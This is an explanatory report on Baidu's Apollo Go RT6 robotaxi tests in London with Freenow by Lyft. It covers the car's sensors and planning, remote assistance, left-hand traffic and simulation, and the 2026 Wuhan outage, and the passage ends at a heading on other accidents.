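# Baidu and Lyft's robotaxi tests in London

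## The companies, the car and London's taxi market

On 28 July 2026 the Chinese technology company Baidu began testing self-driving taxis on public roads in Brent, a north-west London borough with both dense city streets and suburbs. Its partner is Freenow, a European taxi app owned by the American ride-hailing company Lyft. Every car has a licensed safety operator who must be ready to take control, and the public cannot ride yet. Lyft (2026) announced the tests and a plan to open the cars to passengers in 2027. By November about 24 cars were driving around Brent, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. Baidu said that no Chinese self-driving car had driven in London traffic before (TechNode, 2026).

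### Assisted, self-driving and driverless cars

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries paying passengers, who book it through an app as they would an Uber. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that uses laser pulses to measure distance and build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings) send data to a computer in the car, whose software steers, accelerates and brakes. The companies and the press already call the cars in Brent robotaxis, although they don't carry paying passengers yet.

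Engineers usually grade automation on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale from zero to five. *Driverless cars in London* (Lewis, 2026), a research paper for the London Assembly, describes the levels. At level zero, a human does all the driving. Levels one and two cover driver assistance, which many new cars now have as standard. This includes lane-centring, which nudges the car back when it starts to drift across its lane markings, and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to match the traffic ahead. A level three car can handle certain tasks by itself in certain conditions but still needs a person's attention. A level four car needs very little human help, usually because its makers have restricted it to an area and conditions it can handle. A level five car could drive anywhere in any weather, and Lewis cites a forecast that none will be on the roads before 2035.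 Robotaxis that already run without a driver, such as those of the American company Waymo, are level four.

The scale is less helpful for deciding whether the person in the driving seat has to watch the road, which matters a good deal in law. In 2022 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, and its Scottish counterpart proposed a simpler division between technology that supports a driver who keeps watching and technology that drives without anyone monitoring it. "Humans either pay attention or they do not," the commissions wrote. The Department for Transport has since stopped using the levels.

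A 1995 experiment that Lewis mentions helps explain why there is so little room in between. A minivan travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego and did about 98 per cent of the steering itself. Somebody still had to watch the road for the whole trip, because nobody could predict where a person would have to steer.

A test car with a safety operator does not fall clearly on either side of the commissions' line, because its developers mean it to drive without supervision but still supervise it for now. From the pavement it looks much like an ordinary car with lane-centring, since both have a person behind the wheel. The ordinary car's owner drives with some help from the system, whereas the test car's software is supposed to do all the driving, and the operator is there for the mistakes that the developers have not found yet.

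In a September 2026 report, also carried by The Irish Times, The New York Times described a trip past Westminster Abbey and Big Ben in a car from the British company Wayve. The safety driver's hands rested on his lap while the steering wheel turned by itself. Phil Farrelly, a black cab driver, told the newspaper that two self-driving cars had met on a one-lane road near Tower Bridge, and neither could get out until the safety drivers took over. He did not say whose cars they were.

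A driverless car, by contrast, has nobody on board who is responsible for the driving. But operators generally provide what the industry calls remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise or direct a car when its software cannot determine how to proceed.

The car in Brent is the RT6, an electric model that Baidu designed for ride-hailing and the sixth generation of its robotaxi. The same model runs driverless in other cities. Vlad (2026) reports in *Baidu's Apollo Go starts testing robotaxis in London with Freenow by Lyft*, an article for the car site ArenaEV, that Baidu provided 3.2 million fully driverless rides from January to March 2026. In London, however, the RT6 needs a human minder.

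The London tests are supervised partly for legal reasons. The government's non-binding Code of Practice for road tests calls for a driver or operator who is "ready, able, and willing" to resume control. According to Lewis's summary of the Code, that person may be inside or outside the car, and Baidu and Freenow have put theirs inside. Carrying passengers with no driver at all would require a national permit and the agreement of London's transport authority. Permits issued elsewhere do not count. Hong Kong gave Baidu permission for a fully driverless trial on 23 July 2026, and by Vlad's account those tests began on 27 July, one day before the supervised ones in Brent.

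Most of Baidu's experience comes from mainland China, where traffic keeps to the right, and a developer that moves to a new city has to find out how well its software copes with the local streets. Waymo does the same. It reports more than 200 million miles on public roads, nearly all of them in the United States, but its London page still describes trained specialists on board during the early trials. The presence of a safety operator is therefore weak evidence that the software is good or bad. It mostly shows how far the developer and the authorities have got in one place.

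### Who the companies are and who does what

Baidu, founded in 2000, is best known for its Chinese search engine and now presents itself as an AI company. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Its robotaxi service and the unit that runs it are both called Apollo Go. According to Vlad, Apollo Go had given the public more than 22 million rides by April 2026 and was available in 27 cities by May.

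Lyft, founded in 2012, is Uber's main rival in the United States. Its app matches passengers with drivers who use their own cars, and the company also rents out bikes and scooters. It does not build cars. Its strategy for self-driving vehicles is to provide a marketplace and manage fleets for companies that have the technology, such as Baidu.

Lyft has customers in London only because it bought Freenow in July 2025. Freenow, which now trades as "Freenow by Lyft", is based in Hamburg and operates in more than 180 cities across nine European countries. Its app offers taxis, private hire cars, rental cars, e-scooters and public transport.

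The division of labour goes back to an agreement that Lyft and Baidu announced in August 2025. Lyft owns the marketplace and the chain of operations, while Baidu provides the vehicles, validates the technology and gives technical support (Baidu, 2025). The arrangement in London is much the same, with Freenow in Lyft's place. Baidu supplies the RT6 and its self-driving system. Freenow contributes what Baidu's press release calls "local expertise", which covers help with testing and running the fleet, and it will take bookings when they begin. Freenow also plans a UK depot for self-driving vehicles, with jobs in servicing and remote operations, Eastern Eye reported. Lyft did not say in its July announcement which company employs the safety operators.

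Lyft wants to offer what it calls a "hybrid network", a single app for both robotaxis and cars with drivers. Freenow has not described in detail how booking would work, but Uber's app, which already works this way in London, gives a fair idea. If a self-driving car is available when a customer orders, the app offers it at about the same price, and a customer who declines gets a car with a driver. This lets the company that owns the app start with a handful of robotaxis and still serve everyone, whereas a company with only robotaxis needs a large fleet to keep waiting times bearable. Lyft also claims that the extra cars will mean faster pickups, but a couple of dozen cars could hardly make a noticeable difference outside Brent.

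Waymo develops its own driving system, manages its London fleet and plans to take bookings there through its own app. With Freenow and Baidu, by contrast, a passenger would deal with one company while another company's software drove the car.

Baidu is also working with Lyft's rival Uber in London. TechNode noted that on the day Freenow announced its tests, Uber said Apollo Go vehicles were now on the city's public roads. Fortune (2026) had reported months earlier, in February, that Baidu was teaming up with both companies for London. If both plans go ahead, Londoners may be able to order a Baidu car through either company's app.

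### The two taxi trades and Transport for London

These cars would enter a market that already has two licensed trades. A black cab is a licensed London taxi, and its driver may pick up people who hail it in the street. To get a licence, drivers must pass a test called the Knowledge, which requires them to more or less memorise over 100 square miles of city streets. A private hire vehicle, or minicab, is a licensed car with a driver, and passengers must book it in advance. An Uber is legally a private hire vehicle, even when it is booked only a few minutes ahead.

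London's private hire trade is much larger than its black cab trade. It has 120,000 drivers, according to TaxiPoint's *Autonomous vehicle threat to 120,000 London private hire drivers raised*. The New York Times gave "more than 120,000" as the total for taxi and private hire drivers together, so the figures don't quite match, but by either one black cab drivers are a small minority. Uber alone has about 45,000 licensed drivers on its London app, according to The Londoner, a local news publication. Freenow works with both trades, and its chief executive, Thomas Zimmermann, stresses the company's "deep roots in the taxi industry". In Freenow's hybrid network, an RT6 would appear in the same app as a black cab.

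Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs the city's transport, licenses both black cabs and minicabs. A robotaxi fits neither category well. It resembles a minicab because passengers book it through an app, but the private hire system is designed for minicabs with drivers, who also need a licence.

TfL's powers over a self-driving car therefore depend on who is in it. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), a report by its transport committee, describes two cases. TfL has no say over tests on London's roads, because the national government gives permission for those. The government also issues permits for driverless passenger services, but it needs TfL's consent. In a third case, where a self-driving car carries paying passengers with a licensed driver at the wheel, TfL can treat the car as a minicab and use its ordinary licensing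 powers. It did this for Uber and Wayve in August 2026, approving up to 15 cars for a year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026).

The tests in Brent fall under the first case. Freenow and Lyft have nevertheless had what Lyft calls extensive discussions with TfL, whose consent they will need if they want to carry passengers without safety operators.

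Two rivals were ahead of Baidu and Freenow in London in the autumn of 2026. Wayve and Uber have come closest to a normal taxi service. Since early September their electric Ford Mustangs have carried passengers who book through Uber's app, always with a safety driver. The New York Times put the number of cars at 15, The Londoner at 12. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is testing Jaguar I-Pace cars without passengers. Its listed test area covers the City of London and 19 boroughs, including Brent. Waymo had hoped to open a full service by September 2026 but did not. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, from November, puts the British launch in 2027 at the earliest, and LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* also says the company plans to launch that year. The California ban covers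 motorways and followed several incidents in which Waymo cars drove into construction zones. Waymo then suspended motorway trips in the rest of the United States as well. As of November 2026 no company was running a driverless passenger service in London.

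## How the Apollo RT6 drives and is adapted to a new city

The RT6, which Baidu unveiled on 20 July 2022, was designed as a robotaxi, whereas the company's earlier robotaxis were ordinary cars fitted with sensors and computers. It is 4.76 metres long and has sliding doors, a flat floor and a detachable steering wheel. Baidu (2022) put the cost at 250,000 yuan per car, about $37,000 at the time, and suggested that removing the wheel would make room for a vending machine, a desk or a games console.

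The RT6 still has a steering wheel. Chinese rules did not yet allow cars without one on the road, according to The National's *Baidu's self-driving car with detachable steering wheel likely to hit China roads* (2022). In *Comparing Robotaxis*, an account of his rides in Wuhan in early 2025, Bryant Walker Smith describes a covered steering wheel, one passenger seat in front and two in the back.

### Sensors, computers and backups

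Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Baidu reveals low-cost Level 4 AV for 2023 deployment on Apollo Go* lists 38 sensors on the car that Baidu announced: eight lidars, six radars, 12 cameras and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Each kind makes up for weaknesses in the others. Cameras can detect the colour of a traffic light, which lidars can't, but lidars measure distance directly and work in the dark. Radar copes better with rain and fog, and ultrasonic sensors detect things within a few metres of the car. Two computing units, together capable of up to 1,200 trillion operations a second, process the data.

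A driverless car must still be able to stop if a single part breaks, so it usually has redundancy, meaning a second system that can do the job if the first one fails. 42HOW's *This time Baidu won* (2022) lists seven kinds of redundancy in the RT6, covering the electronic architecture, sensors, computing, brakes, steering, power supply and 5G connection. Baidu now counts ten, and its product page, *Apollo Automotive Robot*, adds cooling and the system that works out the car's position. The RT6's entry in *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts the probability of system failure below one in 100 million. That figure means little because the entry doesn't specify whether it is per hour, per trip or per kilometre.

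The version now in service is cheaper than the one Baidu showed in 2022 and may have fewer lidars. Gabriella's *Baidu Apollo launches Apollo ADFM large model* (2024), an article for the car-industry site Gasgoo, reports that Baidu launched it in Wuhan in May 2024 at about 200,000 yuan, 60 per cent less than its predecessor. Two months later Gabriella (2024) gave an official price of 204,600 yuan and reported that each car had four main lidars from the Chinese manufacturer Hesai, with a range of more than 200 metres. Kumar's *How safe are driverless cars in Dubai?* also lists four lidars, along with 12 cameras and six radars.

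But Electric Vehicle Web's *We check out the Apollo RT6 autonomous taxi* (2026), about RT6s on trial in Switzerland, still lists eight lidars and 38 sensors, and the ITU entry lists 40 sensors. Hesai supplies only the primary lidars, so the lower count may leave out smaller units. The higher count may repeat the 2022 specification. The cars in Brent probably have at least four lidars, but these sources don't establish the exact number.

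### One driving decision, step by step

An RT6 on a side street in Brent might meet an oncoming van where parked cars on both sides leave room for only one of them to pass. Baidu's research papers and the open-source version of Apollo, its driving platform, describe in some detail how software can handle this. They describe a modular system, in which separate programs each do one job and pass on the result.

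In the first step, perception, neural networks turn data from the cameras, lidars and radars into a list of objects, each with a position, size and speed. The list would include the van, the parked cars and perhaps a cyclist behind the van.

The software also needs the RT6's position. An ordinary satellite fix can be about 10 metres out, which on this street could place the car inside a house. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes Baidu's solution. The company first prepares a lidar map, a grid that records the ground height and typical strength of the laser reflection in each cell. On the road, the software shifts the latest lidar scan over the map to find the closest match. It combines the result with corrected satellite data and readings from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. In tests on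 more than 60 km of city driving, the typical error was 5 to 10 centimetres.

A high-definition map adds the lanes, traffic lights and road markings. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that this helps when the sensors can't detect something, such as a traffic light behind a lorry. The map can't show where people have parked that morning.

The prediction software then estimates where the van will go over the next few seconds. The van might keep coming, slow down or pull into a gap between the parked cars, and the RT6 should respond differently to each. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of self-driving systems, lists several neural networks that make such predictions in version 9.0 of open-source Apollo.

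The planning software then chooses a path and a speed. Open-source Apollo first classifies the situation as one of 14 "scenes", according to *SafePlanner* (2026), a study of how to test this part of the software. One scene is a right turn at traffic lights without a separate signal to hold back other traffic. An earlier version of the planner, described in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), treated traffic laws as fixed limits but chose whether to yield, overtake or "nudge" past an obstacle depending on the situation.

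For an oncoming vehicle like the van, the planner cuts the predicted route into points in time. It compares them with where the RT6 would be at the same moments if it kept to its previous plan, and marks the stretch of road where the two would overlap. Then it generates many possible paths and gives each one a cost:

total cost = smoothness cost + obstacle cost + guidance cost

Sharp or sudden steering raises the smoothness cost. The guidance cost rises as the path strays from the ideal line, usually the middle of the lane. The obstacle cost is zero if the car is far enough from everything, rises as the gap shrinks, and becomes enormous once the gap is smaller than a safety buffer. The planner picks the path with the lowest total cost, smooths it and works out a speed for each point along it. The plan covers at least eight seconds or 200 metres. At 20 mph, the car travels about 70 metres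 in eight seconds.

In Brent, every path past the van would cut into the safety buffer, so the RT6 has to stop, preferably where the van can still get by. If the software predicts that the van will pull in, the RT6 can keep moving slowly.

Finally, the control software converts the planned points and speeds into steering, braking and acceleration, as *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. The cycle repeats continuously. Fan and colleagues say the system could react to an emergency within 100 milliseconds, compared with 300 milliseconds for a normal human driver.

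It is unclear how much of this still applies to the cars in Brent. The planner that Fan and colleagues describe ran on dozens of cars in 2018. In 2024 Baidu introduced ADFM (Autonomous Driving Foundation Model), a large AI model for driving. According to its product page, ADFM uses human driving data to help produce more natural paths and a vision-language model to interpret city streets. Gopal (2024), in *Baidu Apollo Open Platform upgraded to version 10.0*, reports that ADFM improved the core modules of open-source Apollo, which suggests that the modules were kept, at least in the open-source version.

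Baidu now also claims that Apollo Go runs on "end-to-end" technology, according to IT之家's *用 AI 教 AI 开车，百度 Apollo World 世界模型亮相*, a Chinese news report from November 2026. The term usually means that one learned system turns sensor data into driving decisions. Baidu has not published ADFM's design, its training data or an account of which hand-written rules remain. The RT6 still has to solve the problems that the van poses, but it may no longer solve them in separate steps.

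### When the car gets stuck or breaks down

If the van's driver also stops and waits, neither vehicle can move, even though nothing has malfunctioned. This is roughly what happened to the two self-driving cars near Tower Bridge, and their safety drivers had to resolve it. With nobody on board, remote staff would have to do that.

Companies differ in what they let remote staff do. In Wuhan, according to Smith, Baidu's remote drivers have controls like a car's and can steer, brake and accelerate the vehicle. Waymo's staff may only advise or assist the software, which keeps driving. Aurora, an American driverless truck company, describes a similar limit in *Company responses to RAO letter*, from Senator Markey's office.

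China Internet Watch's *Baidu announced an expansion of its robotaxi fleet* reported that Baidu was already promoting remote driving in 2021 as a way to get cars around road closures and other abnormal conditions. Smith couldn't tell for certain when a remote driver had taken over on his trips, but he thinks one freed his car when it got stuck on a motorway between two merging streams of traffic.

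Remote driving depends heavily on the mobile network, which has to carry video to the support centre and commands back to the car. At 20 mph a car covers almost nine metres every second, so with a half-second delay the remote driver would see the street from four or five metres behind the car's real position. Delay matters less when remote staff only advise the car, as long as it can wait somewhere safe. The RT6's second 5G link helps if one connection drops, though perhaps not where both are poor.

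If the connection fails completely, the car should reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, such as a stop outside the flow of traffic. Baidu advertises a six-layer strategy for this but has not published the layers. Fan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a safety module would trigger emergency behaviour and warn humans if earlier parts of the software stopped working normally. Smith did not know what a Baidu car would do if its remote driver failed to respond. He argues that the car belongs at level four if it can always reach a safe stop by itself, but level three would arguably be more accurate if it might end up in a dangerous position while it waits.

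Backup brakes and steering don't solve every problem. In Wuhan in 2026, a system malfunction left a number of Apollo Go cars standing in the road, according to AutoTechInsight's *Baidu robo-taxi system failure in Wuhan, China disrupts traffic, raises safety concerns*. On the side street in Brent, a car might have nowhere to pull over. For now, the safety operators can drive it away. The companies' announcement of the London tests doesn't specify whether remote staff there would eventually drive the cars, as in Wuhan, or only advise them.

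### Driving on the left, British rules and new maps

Baidu tries to use the same car from one country to the next. Liang Zhang, who manages Apollo's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Kumar that for Dubai the company had changed only "the algorithm and model". But Dubai, like mainland China, drives on the right. Baidu gained experience with left-hand traffic in Hong Kong, where it began testing its first right-hand-drive car in late 2024. IoT World Today's *Baidu Self-Driving Taxis Approved to Operate in Hong Kong* identifies the model as an RT6 made by Jiangling Motors. The London project builds on that experience, according to Autonet's *Kineski robotaksiji testiraju se na ulicama Londona, vožnje s putnicima od 2027* (2026).

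Adapting the RT6's driving to British roads is harder than moving its steering wheel to the other side. A right turn follows the kerb in mainland China but crosses the oncoming lane in Britain, so Apollo's ready-made scenario for a right turn at traffic lights would need different logic. British roundabouts run clockwise, and drivers joining one must give way to traffic from the right. Gasgoo's *Apollo Go Connects Hong Kong Airport Island to Tung Chung Across Districts* reports that Baidu adjusted its algorithms and did more training to handle right-hand drive and roundabouts in Hong Kong.

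The software also has to handle British signs, which give speed limits in miles per hour, and road markings such as the zigzag lines beside a zebra crossing. Danny O'Gorman, the head of Freenow UK, said during a demonstration drive in October that London was a particularly good place to test because of its speed bumps, narrow streets and many 20 mph roads. He compared the car to someone learning the rules of the road for a driving test, according to Davison's Reuters report, *La société chinoise Baidu teste un robotaxi dans les rues de Londres* (2026).

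Engineers can put a speed bump or a 20 mph limit on a map, but local habits are harder to capture. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Data Driven Prediction Architecture for Autonomous Driving* that moving a trained prediction model to a new area is "difficult most of the time", because the terrain, traffic rules, mix of road users and ways people drive and walk can differ greatly. They built a system for Apollo that automates data labelling, training and tuning for each area, and reported that it made tuning up to 400 per cent more efficient. The system makes retraining quicker, but the retrained model could still mispredict how Londoners drive and walk.

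Pedestrians are one reason. Jaywalking is not an offence in Britain, as *Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026) notes, and Steve McNamara, who leads the black cab drivers' association, told Chan that people constantly walk out in front of cars. The van driver may be even harder to predict, because a British driver might flash the headlights to let the RT6 through or creep forward to claim the gap.

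In Japan Today's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London*, McNamara says that self-driving cars wait too long for a clear road and would sit in parts of London "until Christmas Day". He has an interest in saying so, but Smith also found that Baidu's cars sometimes hesitated where many human drivers would have gone. Helen Pan's *Reimagining Mobility*, a Baidu slide presentation, lists "confident navigation on narrow roads" among the scenarios that Apollo Go can handle, but gives no figures for how well the cars do it.

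Baidu's published method also requires a map of every street, which can go out of date when streets change. Kaity Fischer of Wayve told the news agency AFP that London has 20 times as much road construction as San Francisco. The comparison favours Wayve, whose system relies less on maps, but roadworks do make a lidar scan harder to match to an old map. Wan and colleagues dealt with this partly by using satellite data alongside the lidar, and they reported that Baidu's cars drove themselves through crowded streets despite occasional construction. However, even when the software knows the car's exact position, it still has to work out where to drive if cones have closed the lane.

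Wayve avoids some of this work. According to Chan, its cars use an AI model trained on millions of hours of data from its fleet and don't rely on high-definition maps or on rules for every situation. That may make it easier to start in a new district, but the cars lack the information a map would give them about things their sensors can't currently detect.

Zhang Yushuo (2024), in *Baidu's Apollo Launches World's First Foundation Model Supporting L4 Autonomous Driving*, reports Baidu's claim that ADFM would allow driverless operations in a new city within six months. On that schedule, driverless operations in Brent would be possible by the end of January 2027, six months after the first tests, if permits did not delay them.

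### Apollo World and simulated driving

A test car may drive for a long time before it meets a van in a particular spot, but a simulator can stage that encounter thousands of times, with a faster van, a narrower gap or a child stepping out between the parked cars. On 3 November 2026 Baidu unveiled a simulator called Apollo World, which it says can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day. That equals about three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. The comparison assumes that the real car covers only about 90 km a day.

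Apollo World is a world model, an AI system that predicts how a scene will develop. It generates the data that the car's cameras and lidars would produce, and the driving software responds by steering, braking or accelerating. Apollo World then updates the scene and generates the next moment's data. An earlier research system, *BEVWorld* (2024), shows one way to make these predictions. It compresses camera and lidar data into a shared bird's-eye view and uses that to predict future sensor data.

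The other cars and pedestrians in Apollo World are AI agents that react to the robotaxi, as HK01's *百度披露Apollo World世界模型 無人車虛擬世界路測1天抵現實3年* explains, whereas those in traditional simulators mostly follow a script. If the RT6 slows down, for example, a van might come forward or wait. Baidu turns difficult situations from real trips into repeatable tests and adds new ones, to prepare the software before the cars enter an unfamiliar area. The company says it already uses the system to train and test Apollo Go for operations around the world. Wang Liang, chief architect of Baidu's intelligent driving group, said that a world model should be an "examiner" of safety rather than a maker of impressive videos.

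However, a simulator can misjudge the software it tests, and simulating 100,000 km a day doesn't show that it is accurate. *ZYT-World* (2026), which presents another driving simulator, warns that differences between simulated and real cameras can cause perception errors in the driving software. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that current systems capture interactions between road users only approximately. The meeting with the van is one such interaction. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cautions that its own method may underrepresent rare objects and vulnerable road users, and that better benchmark results alone don't justify putting a system on the road.

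More simulated distance doesn't fix such errors. If the simulated van drivers behave like drivers in Shenzhen, another million kilometres will mostly train the software for Shenzhen. Simulation is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. When an RT6 hits a simulated cyclist, engineers can investigate the cause, change the software and replay the scene. If it hits nobody, the software may be good, or the simulator may have left out whatever would have caused a collision. Fleetpoint reports that the test cars in Brent are collecting data as they drive. Baidu can use this data to check whether its simulated drivers and pedestrians behave like real ones in London.

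## Apollo Go's record outside London, 2022 to 2026

Baidu had been running driverless taxis for almost four years when the RT6 reached Brent. On 8 August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing gave the company China's first permits to carry paying passengers in cars with no safety operator on board. Baidu later started driverless services in other Chinese cities, including Shenzhen in 2023, and opened one in Dubai in 2026. In Hong Kong, its first market with traffic on the left, it is now allowed to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat, but it has not opened a commercial service.

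### Wuhan, Dubai and Hong Kong

Wuhan, in central China, became Baidu's largest market. In August 2023 the company extended the service to the city's airport, 25 km from the centre, and its cars began using motorways as well as ordinary streets, S&P Global reported. By 2026 the service covered 3,000 square kilometres, almost twice the area of Greater London, and when it was busiest, its cars averaged 20 trips a day, according to FintecDaily's Chinese news report *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

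Reports differ on the size of the Wuhan fleet. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* gives more than 1,000 driverless cars, while Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400.

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, told investors in May 2026 that Apollo Go had reached "unit economics breakeven" in Wuhan despite low fares, according to MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). The phrase usually means that a car's fares cover the cost of running that car, but not research or head office costs. Baidu does not publish Apollo Go's revenue or profit, according to Hu's *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis*, so outsiders can't check the claim. Li added that fares abroad could be more attractive, which helps explain the interest in Dubai and London.

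Dubai is the precedent for a commercial service outside China. Baidu launched its own booking app there in March 2026 and began driverless commercial rides around the start of April. Passengers can also book through Uber. Baidu (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that by November it had doubled the Dubai fleet and enlarged the service area, but it didn't state the number of cars. The Dubai service shows that Baidu can satisfy a foreign regulator and work with a Western app. It is weaker evidence about driving in London, because traffic in Dubai keeps to the right.

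Hong Kong is closer to London in that respect. Baidu received the territory's first pilot licence for automated vehicles in November 2024 and started testing on Airport Island. It later expanded the tests to Tung Chung, Kowloon East and the south of Hong Kong Island, according to Global Times' *World's first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system* (2026). In February 2026 the Transport Department let staff in a remote control centre monitor cars on the Airport Island routes while backup operators stayed on board. The department later found that these trials met its requirements, and Baidu received the driverless permit in July.

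Baidu described the tests that followed as the world's first driverless tests in a market with right-hand-drive cars and left-hand traffic. They are still small. *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests as Baidu expands trials* (Lam, 2026) reports that the government had issued seven pilot licences for 63 vehicles by June. In November, Baidu's driverless testing was still on Airport Island.

Hong Kong is also a rough test of Baidu's claim that its AI model would allow driverless operations in a new city within six months. The first driverless test there came 20 months after the first licence. Much of that time may have been due to the regulator's caution rather than weaknesses in the software, but Baidu will face a cautious regulator in London too.

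### Rides, cities and kilometres

The totals in circulation in December 2025, when the London plans were taking shape, dated from October. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* lists them as 17 million rides, 22 cities and 240 million km, including 140 million km without a driver. Baidu has since updated most of these figures every quarter. In February it reported a total of 20 million rides (Baidu, 2026), which rose to 22 million as of April (Baidu, 2026). In August it published new totals for cities and distance (Baidu, 2026), and Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) put the number of rides at 23 million. All the numbers below are minimums, except the number of cities.

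| Reported as of | Cities | Rides (millions) | Kilometres (millions) | Driverless km (millions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 22 | 17 | 240 | 140 | HK01 |
| February to April 2026 | 26 | 20 | 300 | 190 | Baidu, Hu, Singh |
| April to May 2026 | 27 | 22 | 330 | 220 | Baidu |
| August 2026 | 28 | 23 | 350 | 240 | Baidu, Quartr |
| October 2026 | 30 | not given | 390 | not given | Baidu |

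The number of cities in what Baidu calls its "global footprint" apparently includes places such as London where the company only runs tests, so it makes the service look more widespread than it is.

Apollo Go's ride total grew much more slowly in the middle of 2026. The service completed 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, with a peak of more than 300,000 in one week, and 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2026. But the overall total rose by less than two million between April and August. Baidu did not give quarterly ride numbers in its results for the second and third quarters. It did report that driverless rides in Shenzhen grew by about 170 per cent from one quarter to the next, and that the whole fleet drove 34 million km from July to September. The most likely reason for the slowdown is that almost nobody in Wuhan could book a car for four months.

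### The Wuhan failure of 31 March 2026

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, traffic police in Wuhan began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars that had stalled in the road. Videos showed the cars on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026).

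A police officer said in a video that the failure had affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Carscoops (2026) puts the number at around 200. The size of the fleet is uncertain, so between a tenth and a half of Baidu's cars in Wuhan may have stopped.

The doors still opened, but passengers stopped in the middle lane of an elevated road had nowhere safe to go, and some stayed in their seats and phoned the police. HK01 relays the account of a Mr Lu, whose car stopped with lorries speeding past on both sides. He couldn't get through on the SOS button, and his calls from the rear screen kept cutting off. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the side of the road, but he still didn't dare get out. Police and an Apollo Go driver reached him after 11 pm. A Ms Zhou got out when a traffic officer happened to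 pass, but she still had to pay her fare.

Other passengers had less trouble. FintecDaily reports that one reached customer service within seconds of pressing the SOS button, was offered a refund and left the car. The screen had shown that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten.

The police said that all passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt. There were collisions, which Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) describes as minor. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a Chinese column published a hundred days later, mentions several drivers who couldn't avoid hitting a car in front. The police notice does not give the time when the last Apollo Go car was off the road. The longest wait passengers described was about two hours.

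### Competing explanations of the cause

The police gave the preliminary cause as a "system failure", while Baidu's customer service staff told passengers there was a network problem. 数智研究社 reports, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk strategy, in this case stopping where they were.

A quite different account appeared in April. According to NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters, investigators had provisionally found that Baidu engineers, without authorisation, ordered the moving cars to stop on the spot so that they could collect data. Carscoops attributes the claim about the command to an unnamed source.

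If the cars failed because they lost their connection, they depended too much on the cloud and need software that can pull them over without it. If engineers sent a command, the connection was working and the cars did as instructed, so better software in the car might not have helped much. Baidu would instead need to limit who can send such a command and how many cars can receive it at once.

NOWnews reported that the final findings were due by the end of May. But in late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times. In September, FintecDaily wrote that Baidu had still not explained the cause or what it had changed. The account of the engineers' command is the more specific of the two, but it relies on anonymous sources and remains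 unconfirmed.

### The freeze on permits and the return to Wuhan

Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. The next day, an official at the city's transport bureau said an investigation had begun and the authorities would publish the findings. Later that month, four national bodies (the transport, industry and public security ministries and the internet regulator) met eight self-driving companies, including Baidu, and told them to inspect their own operations. Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) reported that the industry ministry ordered local governments on 14 April to inspect road tests in their areas. Apollo Go also paused in Dongguan, a southern city, for inspections and safety drills, according to Hu.

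The toughest response to Baidu's outage became public at the end of April, when Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for self-driving vehicles. Companies across the industry could no longer add robotaxis to their fleets, start pilot projects or expand to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Existing services could continue, and Baidu's competitor Pony.ai kept running its cars in four cities.

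The government finished its safety review in late June, and some cities then resumed issuing permits. Officials had meanwhile completed a draft of a compulsory national standard for self-driving systems. 数智研究社 reports that the standard would require a car to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance with its onboard systems.

Wuhan residents saw Apollo Go cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that the public could book rides in the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang, districts mostly on the outskirts and away from the busiest central roads. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that some users had completed trips in the development zone, while others in Caidian had their orders go unanswered for a long time.

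Service resumed after about four months, but only in part. Baidu's November results cover Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong but don't mention Wuhan, which had been its largest market. The first reports that people in Wuhan could book rides again came less than a week after the London tests began.

### Other accidents

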